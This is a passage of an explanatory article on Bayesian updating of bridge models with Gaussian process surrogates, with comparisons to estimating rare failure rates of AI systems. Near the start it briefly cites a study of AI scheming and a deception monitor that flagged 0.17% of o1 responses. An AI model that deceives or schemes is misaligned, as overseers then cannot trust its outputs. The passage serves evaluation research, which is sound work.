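# Bayesian model updating with Gaussian process surrogates, and how far it carries over to estimating AI failure rates

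## Two estimation problems and the tools they share

Bayesian model updating adjusts a computer model of a physical object to fit measurements of that object. An engineer starts with a probability distribution over the model's uncertain parameters, such as the stiffness of old steel or the friction in a support, and revises it when measurements come in. Beck and Katafygiotis brought the method into structural engineering in the 1990s, according to *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025). Engineers now use it to predict how structures respond to loads, to locate damage and to revise estimates of the chance of collapse. Their models are often slow, so they may fit a faster statistical approximation, called a surrogate, to a limited number of runs. The Gaussian process is a common choice because it attaches an uncertainty to every prediction.

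People who test AI systems have a similar problem. They want to know how often a rare failure happens, but they can do only a few runs. Some of them have started to use the engineers' tools.

### A bridge with three measured frequencies

The Old Ada Bridge in Japan was a single-lane steel truss bridge with a main span of 59.2 meters, in service for about 53 years until 2012. *A Vehicle-Integrated Approach to Digital Twin Deployment for Bridges* (Alamdari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a finite element model of it. The model divides the bridge into small pieces, applies the equations of mechanics to each and solves for the whole. It serves as the forward model, the computation that turns parameters into predicted measurements. A detailed three-dimensional model already existed, but running it repeatedly would have taken too much computation, so the team built a simpler two-dimensional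 one.

The simple model predicted that the bridge would vibrate at 3.220, 8.085 and 11.206 hertz in its first three bending modes. Field tests gave 2.975, 6.872 and 9.608 hertz, so the predictions were between 8% and 18% too high. The team suspected that the errors came from the material properties, corroded members, the connections and the supports. It let nine parameters vary: a material stiffness and a cross-section multiplier for each of four groups of members, plus a spring to represent friction at one support. After updating, the largest frequency error was 0.27%.

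The fit is very good, but three frequencies cannot determine nine values on their own. Stiffer steel in one group of members can offset thinner steel in another, so quite different values would have fitted nearly as well. The main reason to want a distribution is that it keeps this information, which an engineer loses by keeping only the best-fitting values.

The frequencies are also only a means of estimating the failure probability, which is the chance that a structure such as a bridge fails over a stated distribution of loads, such as future earthquakes. This probability is what the bridge's owner wants to know. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) classes events with a probability of about one in a thousand or less as rare, and this range includes failures of well-built structures. Estimating such a small probability takes many runs of the model, and run times vary widely. In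 *A finite element model updating method based on global optimization* (2020), a masonry tower model with 193,140 degrees of freedom took 8,469 seconds for 131 evaluations, or about 65 seconds each. A model that simulates a structure's response to an earthquake step by step, including cracking and yielding, can take hours.

### An agent that has not failed yet

The evaluator's problem starts with a system that seems to work. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give a small, clean example in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead, because the running time of that test can leak information about the secret. A parser acts as the judge, the person or program that labels each output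 as a failure or not.

Two thousand runs of either the original model or the fine-tuned one typically contain no failure, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the fine-tuning helped. Measuring both rates by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs in total. Few published safety evaluations come near that number. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming that found no misgrading by one model in 2,800 runs. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which applied a deception monitor to responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of the responses.

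The token example has one fixed prompt, so it concerns a per-query failure probability, the chance that running that prompt again produces a failure. A company deploying a product usually cares about the failure rate over its whole input distribution, meaning the requests users will send and how often they will send each kind. A system can fail very rarely on one prompt and quite often on another, so the overall rate depends on the mix of prompts.

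Hundreds of thousands of runs are feasible when each run is one line of code from a small model. They are much harder to afford with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or roughly $1.84 a run. The cost per run varies widely. On PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate a machine learning paper, each attempt cost about $400 in model usage alone. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a multimodal version. A few thousand runs is a realistic budget for many evaluators.

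But the important questions are often about failures rarer than one in a thousand. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that with large-scale use, low-probability events are eventually certain to happen. A service that handles a million requests a day with a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces about a hundred failures daily.

### What plain counting costs

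The direct method is the same in both fields. Draw loads or requests at random from the distribution of interest, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This is Monte Carlo simulation. Each run yields a 1 for failure or a 0 otherwise, so with $n$ independent runs and a true failure probability $p$, the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative error $\delta$:

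$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p\,\delta^2}$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of failures, so a 10% error takes about 100 failures, whatever the failure rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, that means about a million runs. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives the same rule as about $10^{r+2}$ simulations for a probability of $10^{-r}$.

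The table below shows the formula's results for the masonry tower, at 65 seconds a run, and for an agent, at the leaderboard average of $1.84 a run.

| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% error | Tower model, one run after another | Agent, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 7.5 days | 18,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 75 days | 184,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 years | 1.84 million |
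| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 20 years | 18.4 million |

If each run of the structural model took an hour, the million runs would take 114 years. The runs are independent, so using more machines would shorten the wait, but the total computing would stay the same. Accepting a 50% error helps more, because it requires only four expected failures. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that means 40,000 runs, which is still far more than a few thousand and would cost about $74,000 for the agent.

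If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, an evaluator who does 2,000 runs expects 0.2 failures and has an 82% chance of seeing none. If the rate is one in 1,000, that chance is still 14%. Seeing no failures is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

Counting is still valuable when little is known about where failures lie, because its accuracy depends only on $n$ and $p$. As Beck and Zuev stress, the number of inputs and the shape of the failure region make no difference. Every method that needs fewer samples relies on further knowledge about the system, and can go wrong if that knowledge is mistaken. Engineers commonly use a surrogate to reduce the number of samples, and *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) motivates this by noting that the sample size needed for counting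 grows as $1/p$.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability distribution in the light of data. Write $\theta$ for the unknown parameters and $D$ for the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, expresses how plausible each value of the parameters was before the measurement. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is the distribution over the parameters after the measurement. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant that makes it add up to one. This constant, often called the evidence, doesn't affect the posterior's shape, but it matters when an engineer compares rival models.

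The forward model enters through the likelihood. A measurement is usually assumed to equal the model's prediction plus noise, a set-up that *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (Li and Wang, 2025) explains for beginners. The likelihood of a parameter value is then the probability that the noise equals the difference between the measurement and the prediction for that value.

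A simplified model of the Old Ada Bridge illustrates the arithmetic. Its only unknown is a factor $s$ that multiplies the stiffness of the whole bridge. With the mass fixed, frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so the first frequency is $3.220\sqrt{s}$ hertz. Suppose $s$ takes one of four values with equal prior probability, and the measurement noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 hertz (an invented figure). The measured frequency is 2.975 hertz.

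| Stiffness factor | Prior | Predicted frequency (Hz) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25% | 2.880 | 11.5% |
| 0.85 | 25% | 2.969 | 69.0% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 3.055 | 19.5% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 3.220 | about 4 in a million |

One measurement nearly rules out the model's initial stiffness but leaves substantial uncertainty about which of the other three values is correct. If the noise had been 0.2 hertz, the posterior would have stayed much closer to the prior.

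A posterior over nine continuous parameters is too large to tabulate, so engineers usually draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk that spends more time at plausible parameter values than at implausible ones. The Old Ada team used a variant. In the basic form, every step of the walk needs a fresh run of the forward model, and Yan and colleagues note that for large finite element models this much computation can rule out many approaches. The engineer needs model runs to update the model, and then more to compute a failure probability from it.

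Probability here means a degree of plausibility given incomplete information. This definition suits the engineer, who has only one Old Ada Bridge and so cannot treat the probability of weak diagonals as a frequency across many bridges. The evaluator can also use Bayes' rule, with the failure rate as $\theta$ and the run counts as $D$, and can get an upper bound on the rate even when no failures have been recorded.

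### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, where a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A few runs at chosen inputs therefore yield a prediction, with an uncertainty, at every other input.

The kernel does most of the work. It is the part of the Gaussian process that expresses how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other, and it takes the form of a covariance. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel:

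$$k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the function before any run, and the length-scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls as the inputs move apart. This kernel assumes a very smooth function. Li and Wang list alternatives for rougher functions, and the Matérn family is the best known of these.

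Suppose an analyst has run the expensive model at several inputs and collected the outputs in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between the untested input $x$ and each tested one, and $m$ the mean assumed beforehand ($\mathbf{m}$ at the tested inputs). The prediction at $x$ is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

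$$u(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top} K^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the results so far. The variance starts at its value before any run and shrinks according to how informative the tested inputs are about $x$.

Take three tested inputs, 0, 1 and 3, with outputs −0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, and ask for the value at 2. Set the prior mean to zero and both $\sigma_0$ and $\ell$ to one. Inputs one unit apart then have a kernel value of 0.607, inputs two units apart 0.135, and inputs three units apart 0.011. Working through the matrix algebra gives the three outputs weights of −0.31, 0.73 and 0.51, so the predicted mean is

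$$(-0.31)(-0.5) + (0.73)(0.2) + (0.51)(1.0) \approx 0.81$$

The variance is 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54 and a 95% range from about −0.25 to 1.87. At an input of 6, far from all three runs, the mean falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation returns to 1.00, so the prediction is almost the same as the prior.

Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the runs were, not on their outputs, so a surprising result cannot increase it. The kernel's settings also strongly affect the variance. Doubling the length-scale to 2 in the same example barely moves the prediction, from 0.81 to 0.80, but cuts the standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.10. Analysts normally estimate the length-scale from the runs, and three runs provide little information about it. A narrow error band from a Gaussian process may therefore come from plenty of nearby data or from a strong assumption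 of smoothness.

The formulas above treat each output as exact, which fits a finite element model that returns the same answer every time. For noisy outputs, the analyst adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, and the prediction no longer has to pass through every data point. An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so the evaluator will nearly always need to account for noise.

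### What connects a measurement to a failure

Both people can use all of this mathematics. They differ in what they know about the system before the first run.

A project on highway bridges in Virginia, where 933 of 12,925 structures had no plans on file, illustrates the engineer's estimation problem. In *Finite Element Model Updating-based Load Rating of Bridges with Incomplete As-Built Information*, Dizaji, Harris and colleagues (2026) studied four bridges that did have plans but treated key details as unknown. They drove loaded trucks across the bridges, recorded strains, deflections, rotations and vibration frequencies, and adjusted a finite element model until it agreed with the measurements. They used the adjusted model to estimate the area of reinforcing steel and the stiffness of the concrete, then calculated the load each bridge could carry from those estimates. The resulting ratings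 differed from the target ratings by 0 to 17%. They searched for a best fit and did not compute a posterior, but Bayesian updating relies on the same chain of reasoning.

The steel area of a beam governs both how far the beam bends under a truck and the load at which it fails, and mechanics supplies an equation for each. Engineers write the condition for failure as a limit state function of loads and strengths, which is zero or negative when the structure fails. A simple example is capacity minus load effect. Measurements of a safe bridge inform the function's parameters, and engineers can then evaluate the function at loads the bridge has never carried.

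The evaluator has prompts, outputs and a judge's labels. With access to the model's internals, there may also be token probabilities or activations, which carry more information than a label does. The engineer has an equation that links what was measured to what would fail. The evaluator has no established equation for calculating how often the agent will leak a secret or delete the wrong files from a quantity estimated on a thousand ordinary, successful runs.

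## Updating a structural model from test data

Engineers adjusted computer models to match measurements well before they used Bayes' rule, usually by searching for the parameter values with the smallest error. Beck and Katafygiotis (1998), in *Updating Models and Their Uncertainties. I*, replaced the single best model with a probability distribution over a class of models. They wanted to better predict how a structure would respond to a given load and to quantify the accuracy of those predictions. Their framework also allows for cases where several quite different models fit the data equally well.

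The procedure still runs in roughly the same order. The engineer chooses the uncertain parameters and their physical bounds, writes the forward model, sets priors, writes a likelihood that includes the measurement error, computes the posterior and checks the fit.

### Parameters, forward model and priors

A finite element model of a bridge contains hundreds of properties that could be wrong, while a vibration test may yield only a dozen or so frequencies. Engineers shorten the list with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change each property slightly, rerun the model and see how far the predicted frequencies move. If changing a property moves none of them, the test cannot be used to estimate it. Moravej, Chan and colleagues, in *Application of Gaussian process metamodel in structural finite element model updating*, studied a six-meter concrete box girder in a laboratory and kept five parameters.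 Three were the stiffness of the concrete in the bottom slab, the web and the top slab, and two were the vertical stiffness of the supports. On a large bridge, engineers often use one parameter for a group of members that affect the frequencies in similar ways.

Each parameter needs physically sensible bounds; a stiffness, for instance, cannot be negative. The bounds should not be too tight, because Bayes' rule gives zero posterior probability to any value with zero prior probability, however strongly the data favor it.

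For a vibration test, the forward model solves this equation for each mode:

$$K(\theta)\,\phi = \omega^2 M(\theta)\,\phi$$

$K$ is the structure's stiffness matrix and $M$ is its mass matrix, and both depend on the parameters $\theta$. Solving the equation gives $\omega$, which is $2\pi$ times the natural frequency, and the mode shape $\phi$, the pattern in which the structure moves at that frequency. The equation assumes that the structure responds linearly, which is a good approximation for the small vibrations that traffic and wind cause.

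The prior comes from drawings, material tests and experience with similar structures. Moravej and colleagues centered their prior for the concrete's stiffness on the design value, 32 gigapascals, and consulted earlier studies and codes of practice. Engineers who know little beyond a parameter's bounds often use a uniform prior between them. The more they trust the drawings, the narrower they make it. In *Sequential multiple importance sampling for high-dimensional Bayesian inference* (2025), the prior for a benchmark building lets each stiffness multiplier range from 0 to 1.5 but each mass multiplier only from 0.9 to 1.1.

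To detect damage in bridges with permanent sensors, Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini (2025), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*, used normal priors centered on the undamaged values and truncated at the parameter bounds. The method therefore infers damage only when the measurements shift the parameter estimates away from those values. Such monitoring is spreading, and they describe an Italian program, launched in 2022 with €275 million, to equip 1,000 bridges with continuous vibration monitoring by 2026.

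### The likelihood and its error term

Most engineers assume normally distributed errors with mean zero. Let $f_r$ be the measured frequency of mode $r$, $\hat f_r(\theta)$ the model's prediction and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the error. If the errors are also independent, the likelihood is

$$p(D \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_r \frac{\left(f_r - \hat f_r(\theta)\right)^2}{\sigma_r^2}\right)$$

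A prediction that misses the measurement by three standard deviations has a likelihood about 90 times lower than an exact match. Mode shapes add similar terms. *Bayesian model updating via streamlined Bayesian active learning cubature* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute errors, written as above, from relative errors, which suit measurements whose error grows with their size.

Choosing $\sigma_r$ is hard because it has to cover the model's error as well as instrument noise. No finite element model reproduces a real structure exactly, even at its best parameter values. In an earlier paper, *Updating of a Model and its Uncertainties Utilizing Dynamic Test Data* (1991), Beck and Katafygiotis treated instrument noise as negligible next to this model error.

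An engineer who underestimates this error gets a posterior that is too narrow and may be centered on the wrong values. Asadollahi, Huang and Li (2018) used simulated data to demonstrate this in *Bayesian Finite Element Model Updating and Assessment of Cable-Stayed Bridges*. They generated ten noisy data sets from a bridge model with 12 parameters and fitted a cruder model with four. When they fixed the size of the error at an estimate from the data, the posterior samples clustered tightly around the wrong values. Averaging over all plausible error sizes instead reduced the largest frequency error from 6.9% to 3.6%.

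### A structure with one unknown stiffness

Take a structure that behaves like a single mass on a spring. Its mass is 10,000 kilograms, which the engineer knows. The drawings suggest a stiffness $k$ of 4.0 meganewtons per meter (MN/m), and the engineer gives this prior a standard deviation of 0.8. The forward model is one line:

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

At 4.0 MN/m it predicts 3.18 hertz. A vibration test gives 3.00 hertz with a standard error of 1%, or 0.03 hertz. Solving the equation for the stiffness gives

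$$k = m(2\pi f)^2 = 10{,}000 \times (18.85)^2 \approx 3.553 \text{ MN/m}$$

Stiffness depends on the square of frequency, so an error of 1% in the frequency becomes about 2% in the stiffness, or 0.071 MN/m.

The prior and the measurement are now both normal distributions over $k$. Bayes' rule combines them by weighting each mean by the inverse of its variance. The prior's weight is $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$ and the measurement's is $1/0.071^2 \approx 198$, so the posterior mean and standard deviation are

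$$\mu = \frac{1.56 \times 4.0 + 198 \times 3.553}{1.56 + 198} \approx 3.56, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.56 + 198}} \approx 0.07$$

The test cut the uncertainty by a factor of 11. The prior contributes less than 1% of the weight in the updated estimate, so starting from 5.0 instead of 4.0 would have raised that estimate by less than 0.01.

The updated model's prediction of 3.00 hertz does not test the model, because fitting one free parameter to one measurement was bound to give a good match. Measuring something other than frequency would be more informative. For example, a steady horizontal pull of 10 kilonewtons should move the mass by 2.8 millimeters if the updated stiffness is right, and by 2.5 millimeters if the drawings were right.

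### Four ways to compute the posterior

The arithmetic above works because there is one parameter and the forward model is almost a straight line over the range that matters. With a dozen parameters, the posterior for a finite element model rarely has a formula, so engineers approximate it or draw samples from it.

The Laplace approximation is the cheapest method. The engineer finds the peak of the posterior, $\hat\theta$, and fits a normal distribution to its curvature there:

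$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \log p(\hat\theta \mid D) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the negative log posterior, and its inverse is the covariance of the approximation. With 12 parameters, estimating $H$ by slightly changing each parameter and each pair of parameters takes about 300 model runs, in addition to those used to find the peak. For the single stiffness, the method gives the same 3.56 and 0.07. It suits problems with plenty of data and one clear peak. If there are a few separate peaks, Beck and Katafygiotis put a normal distribution on each and weight them. Li and colleagues warn that such local approximations may perform poorly when the model is strongly nonlinear or the posterior is far from normal.

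Markov chain Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. In the version that Tomassini and colleagues use, the computer starts at some $\theta$, proposes a nearby value $\theta'$ and divides the posterior density at $\theta'$ by the density at $\theta$. The evidence, the constant that is hard to calculate, cancels out of this ratio. If $\theta'$ has the higher density, the chain moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, $\theta$ is counted again. In the stiffness example, a chain at 3.60 MN/m that proposes 3.70 would move there about 16% of the time. After an initial stretch, which the engineer discards, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

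*Sensor-Informed Probabilistic Bridge Reliability Analysis* (2026) describes Markov chain Monte Carlo as still the standard approach when monitoring data arrive in batches and there is enough computing time to run the model repeatedly. It is hard to tell when the chain has converged. The chain can also stay near one peak of the posterior and never find another. If the posterior occupies a tiny part of the prior's range, the sampler rejects most proposals and the chain hardly moves.

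Ching and Chen designed transitional Markov chain Monte Carlo for posteriors of this kind. Instead of sampling the posterior directly, the method in *Transitional Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method for Bayesian Model Updating* (2007) samples a series of easier distributions that lead to it:

$$p_j(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)^{s_j}, \qquad 0 = s_0 < s_1 < \dots < s_J = 1$$

At $s_0 = 0$ the data have no influence, so the algorithm draws a set of samples, often 1,000, from the prior. It then raises the exponent by a small increment, which it chooses itself, and gives each sample the weight $p(D \mid \theta)^{s_{j+1} - s_j}$, so samples that fit the data better count for more. It redraws the set in proportion to these weights and moves the samples with short Markov chains so that the set does not fill up with copies. The cycle repeats until the exponent reaches one. Multiplying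 the average weights from all the stages gives an estimate of the evidence, which engineers can use to compare models. The method can also handle a posterior with several peaks, since the early samples cover the whole prior.

Straub and Papaioannou took another route in *Bayesian updating with structural reliability methods* (2015), whose method goes by the acronym BUS. They started from rejection sampling, the simplest way to sample a posterior. Draw $\theta$ from the prior and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and keep $\theta$ only if $u \le c\,L(\theta)$. Here $L$ is the likelihood, and $c$ is a constant small enough that $c\,L(\theta)$ never exceeds one. The samples that survive follow the posterior exactly. Now define

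$$h(\theta, u) = u - c\,L(\theta)$$

The rule keeps a sample when $h$ is zero or negative, the same form as the failure condition for a limit state function. Keeping a sample therefore counts as a structural failure in the calculation, though nothing physical has failed.

The relabeling is useful because acceptance is often a rare event. In the stiffness example, rejection sampling keeps about one draw in 13. If six independent parameters were each as well determined, it would keep about one in five million. Structural engineers already have methods for finding such small acceptance regions, such as subset simulation, which works inward through a sequence of nested regions.

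Straub, Papaioannou and Betz (2016), in *Bayesian analysis of rare events*, found that replacing the edge of the region with a flat surface sometimes took only a few model runs, but that subset simulation was generally more robust. BUS suits an engineer who also wants a failure probability, because the same algorithm can update the model and estimate that probability. If the constant $c$ is too large, BUS treats all the best-fitting values as equally plausible, and if it is too small, BUS wastes runs.

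### Why sampling takes tens of thousands of runs

Every sample requires a run of the forward model, even if the algorithm then rejects it. Successive values in a chain also resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent draws. In the simulated test by Asadollahi and colleagues, transitional sampling used about 20 stages of 1,000 samples, or 20,000 in all. This took about 15 hours, or 2.7 seconds a sample.

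With field data, the same team needed about 85 stages, or 85,000 samples, for each of two models, one with four parameters and the other with 12. The increase is therefore more likely due to the amount of data than to the number of parameters, since the simulated test used ten data sets and the field study about 400. More data make the posterior narrower, and a narrow posterior takes more stages to reach from a broad prior.

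The masonry tower model takes 65 seconds per run, so 20,000 runs would take 15 days and 85,000 would take 64 days, unless the engineer replaced the model with a surrogate.

### When the data cannot separate two parameters

To check the fit, the engineer draws parameter values from the posterior, runs the model with each and compares the predictions with the measurements, preferably including some not used in the updating. A good fit does not show that the parameters are right, but a bad one means that something is wrong with the model, the bounds or the data.

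Suppose the engineer in the stiffness example is also unsure of the mass and gives it a standard deviation of 5%, or 500 kilograms. The frequency depends only on the ratio $k/m$, so it stays at 3.00 hertz if stiffness and mass increase in the same proportion. The measurement therefore determines the ratio to within about 2% but leaves the stiffness and mass individually less certain.

| | Mass known | Mass uncertain by 5% |
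|---|---|---|
| Posterior stiffness (MN/m) | 3.56 ± 0.07 | 3.58 ± 0.19 |
| Posterior mass (kg) | 10,000 | 10,060 ± 490 |
| Correlation between the two | none | 0.93 |

The engineer has learned almost nothing about the mass from the test, and the stiffness is now more than twice as uncertain. A perfect frequency measurement would only reduce the 0.19 to 0.17. Weighing the structure or measuring its deflection under a known force would help much more. Predictions that depend on the ratio of stiffness to mass, such as the frequency, are still accurate.

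Correlations like this can arise even when the priors are independent. In *High-Fidelity Numerical Modeling for the Mechanical Characterization of a Full-Scale Test Bridge* (2026), engineers used measured reaction forces to infer how far two supports had settled. The problem is linear and the distributions are normal, so the posterior has an exact formula. The observations made the plausible values of one settlement depend on the other.

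Beck and Katafygiotis defined terms for the general problem. A parameter is globally identifiable if one value fits the data best, locally identifiable if several separate values fit best equally well, and unidentifiable if the best values form a continuous line or surface.

A building model can have many separate sets of best stiffness values. Beck and Katafygiotis cite a 1978 result that if engineers record the motion of an $N$-story building only at the base and the roof, up to $N!$ different distributions of stiffness can produce the same roof motion. For ten stories, that is up to 3.6 million. With two stories and equal floor masses, the frequencies depend on $k_1 + 2k_2$ and $k_1 k_2$, where $k_1$ is the stiffness of the lower story and $k_2$ that of the upper. Values of 100 and 80 MN/m give 260 and 8,000, and so do 160 and 50. Under the same ground shaking, the two buildings also have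 identical roof motion, although the upper story of one is much less stiff. A sensor on the first floor would distinguish them. *Updating Models and Their Uncertainties. II* (Katafygiotis and Beck, 1998) gives an algorithm for finding all such equivalent models in a class.

In the unidentifiable case, *A probabilistic approach to structural model updating* (1998) describes a posterior that concentrates around an extended and very complicated surface rather than an isolated peak. The Laplace approximation fails because the posterior has no curvature along this surface. Sampling still works in principle, and Beck and Au applied Markov chain Monte Carlo to an unidentifiable steel or concrete frame model in *Bayesian updating of structural models and reliability* (2002). The engineer can also merge the parameters that the data cannot separate, or use the prior to choose between them. The report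 on the structure should mention any choice based on the prior, since the measurements don't support it.

### The Jindo Bridge

Asadollahi and colleagues updated a model of one of the two side-by-side cable-stayed bridges that make up the Jindo Bridge in South Korea. The bridge they modeled has a main span of 344 meters and two side spans of 70 meters. A network of 113 wireless sensor nodes recorded accelerations from September 2011 to August 2012. The team extracted about 400 sets of frequencies and mode shapes from these recordings, covering 14 modes, of which nine were vertical, four lateral and one torsional (twisting). Frequencies fell as the temperature rose, so the team removed that trend before updating the model.

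The team began the sensitivity analysis with 260 properties of the deck, sorted them by their effects on the frequencies, and ended up with 12 parameters, three for each of four kinds of property. The priors were uniform. They let stiffness properties vary by only 5% either way, because the team had detailed information about the steel sections. They let mass rise by up to 80%, because the initial model included only the main structural members and the concrete deck slab alone would add about 40%. The benchmark building's priors were instead wide for stiffness and narrow for mass.

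The likelihood used all 14 frequencies and the first three vertical mode shapes. The table shows the results as multiples of the initial values.

| Property | Prior range | Posterior means of the three groups | Posterior standard deviation, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.80–1.80 | 1.22, 1.56, 1.80 | 0.04–0.08% |
| Stiffness of the material | 0.95–1.05 | 1.02, 0.97, 1.00 | 0.005–0.05% |
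| Moment of inertia, first axis | 0.95–1.05 | 0.95, 1.02, 0.97 | 0.02–0.26% |
| Moment of inertia, second axis | 0.95–1.05 | 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.02–0.09% |

The moment of inertia measures how well a cross-section's shape resists bending. Most of the change was in the mass, and an increase makes sense given what the initial model left out. The update brought 11 of the model's 14 frequencies closer to the measurements and moved the other three further away.

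| Mode | Measured (Hz) | Predicted from the prior (Hz) | Predicted from the posterior (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vertical | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Third vertical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| Fifth vertical | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| First lateral | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Fourth lateral | 3.36 | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| Torsional | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.53 |

Extra mass lowers every frequency. This improved the predictions that were much too high, but the prediction for the fourth lateral frequency was already too low and ended up 31% off. The narrow stiffness bounds left little room to correct it. Asadollahi and colleagues consider the errors in the lower modes, generally under 10%, acceptable for assessing damage.

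They also fitted a simpler model with one parameter for each kind of property. The 12-parameter model's log evidence was about 37,000 higher, so its posterior probability was 1.00 to two decimal places. That probability only compares the two models, so the 12-parameter model can still be wrong about the fourth lateral mode.

Two of the posterior means lie almost exactly on their bounds. The third mass group was 1.795, against an upper limit of 1.80, and one moment of inertia was at its lower limit of 0.95. This usually means the data would be fitted better by values outside the allowed range. Either the bounds were too tight or these parameters were compensating for an error somewhere else in the model.

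The tiny standard deviations need similar caution. The likelihood treats the 400 data sets as independent, and averaging 400 independent errors shrinks their effect by a factor of 20. But a mistake in the model's connections or supports affects all 400 sets in the same way and does not average out. Asadollahi and colleagues attribute the remaining misfit partly to noise in the field data, and suggest collecting more and better data and identifying more modes. New modes could reveal errors in the model, while more recordings of the same 14 modes would mainly narrow the posterior. The posterior already puts the stiffness of one group of steel members within about 0.01%, even though the model's prediction of one measured frequency is off by almost a third.

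## Replacing the expensive model with a Gaussian process

Updating the Jindo Bridge model took about 85,000 runs for each of its two versions. When only a few parameters are unknown, a Gaussian process surrogate can often give nearly the same posterior from ten to a few hundred runs. The engineer fits the surrogate to those runs, and the sampler then calls it instead of the finite element model. In *Bayesian system identification of civil engineering structures using high resolution optic fibre* (Martínez Colán, 2022), a master's thesis on a bridge in Amsterdam, one run of the finite element model took 25 minutes and one surrogate prediction took 83 microseconds.

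### Response, likelihood or log-likelihood

The engineer first has to decide what the surrogate should predict. It can predict the model's response, such as a frequency or a strain, and the engineer then calculates the likelihood from it. It can also predict the likelihood or its logarithm directly.

The structure with one unknown stiffness shows how different these quantities are. Suppose the engineer runs the structure's model at five stiffness values. The measured frequency is still 3.00 hertz with a standard error of 0.03, and a perfect match has a likelihood of one.

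| Stiffness (MN/m) | Frequency (Hz) | Log-likelihood | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | −312 | about $10^{-135}$ |
| 3 | 2.76 | −33 | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 4 | 3.18 | −19 | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | 3.56 | −173 | about $10^{-75}$ |
| 6 | 3.90 | −448 | about $10^{-195}$ |

All five likelihoods are almost zero, so a Gaussian process fitted to them would predict zero everywhere and miss the peak at 3.55. The frequencies lie on a gentle curve, which five runs determine well. The log-likelihood is smooth too, and its peak clearly falls between 3 and 4. But its values span more than 400 units, while the posterior's shape depends on differences of one or two.

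Valdebenito, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian model updating with controlled Gaussian process predictive uncertainty*, argue for approximating the response rather than the likelihood, because a likelihood can be sharply peaked and highly nonlinear, while the response is usually smoother. A response surrogate also doesn't depend on the measurements, so the engineer can reuse it when new data arrive. However, the usual construction needs a separate Gaussian process for every measured quantity. This is manageable for three frequencies, but Valdebenito and colleagues accept that the approach may become inefficient when there are many outputs, as with a signal recorded over time.

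Bridge 705 in Amsterdam is a seven-span concrete bridge from 1962 that carries trams and cars. In 2018 engineers closed it for a couple of nights, parked heavy sand trucks on it and measured how it deformed. An optical fiber under the deck recorded the strain about every ten centimeters. With one truck in 13 positions, this gives up to about 7,400 readings, and the errors of neighboring readings are correlated. Computing the likelihood of these readings once took 9.2 seconds, even with the model's predictions already computed. For the 340,000 samples that Martínez Colán planned, the likelihood calculations alone would take 36 days. A surrogate for the logarithm of prior times likelihood replaces both this calculation and the finite element run.

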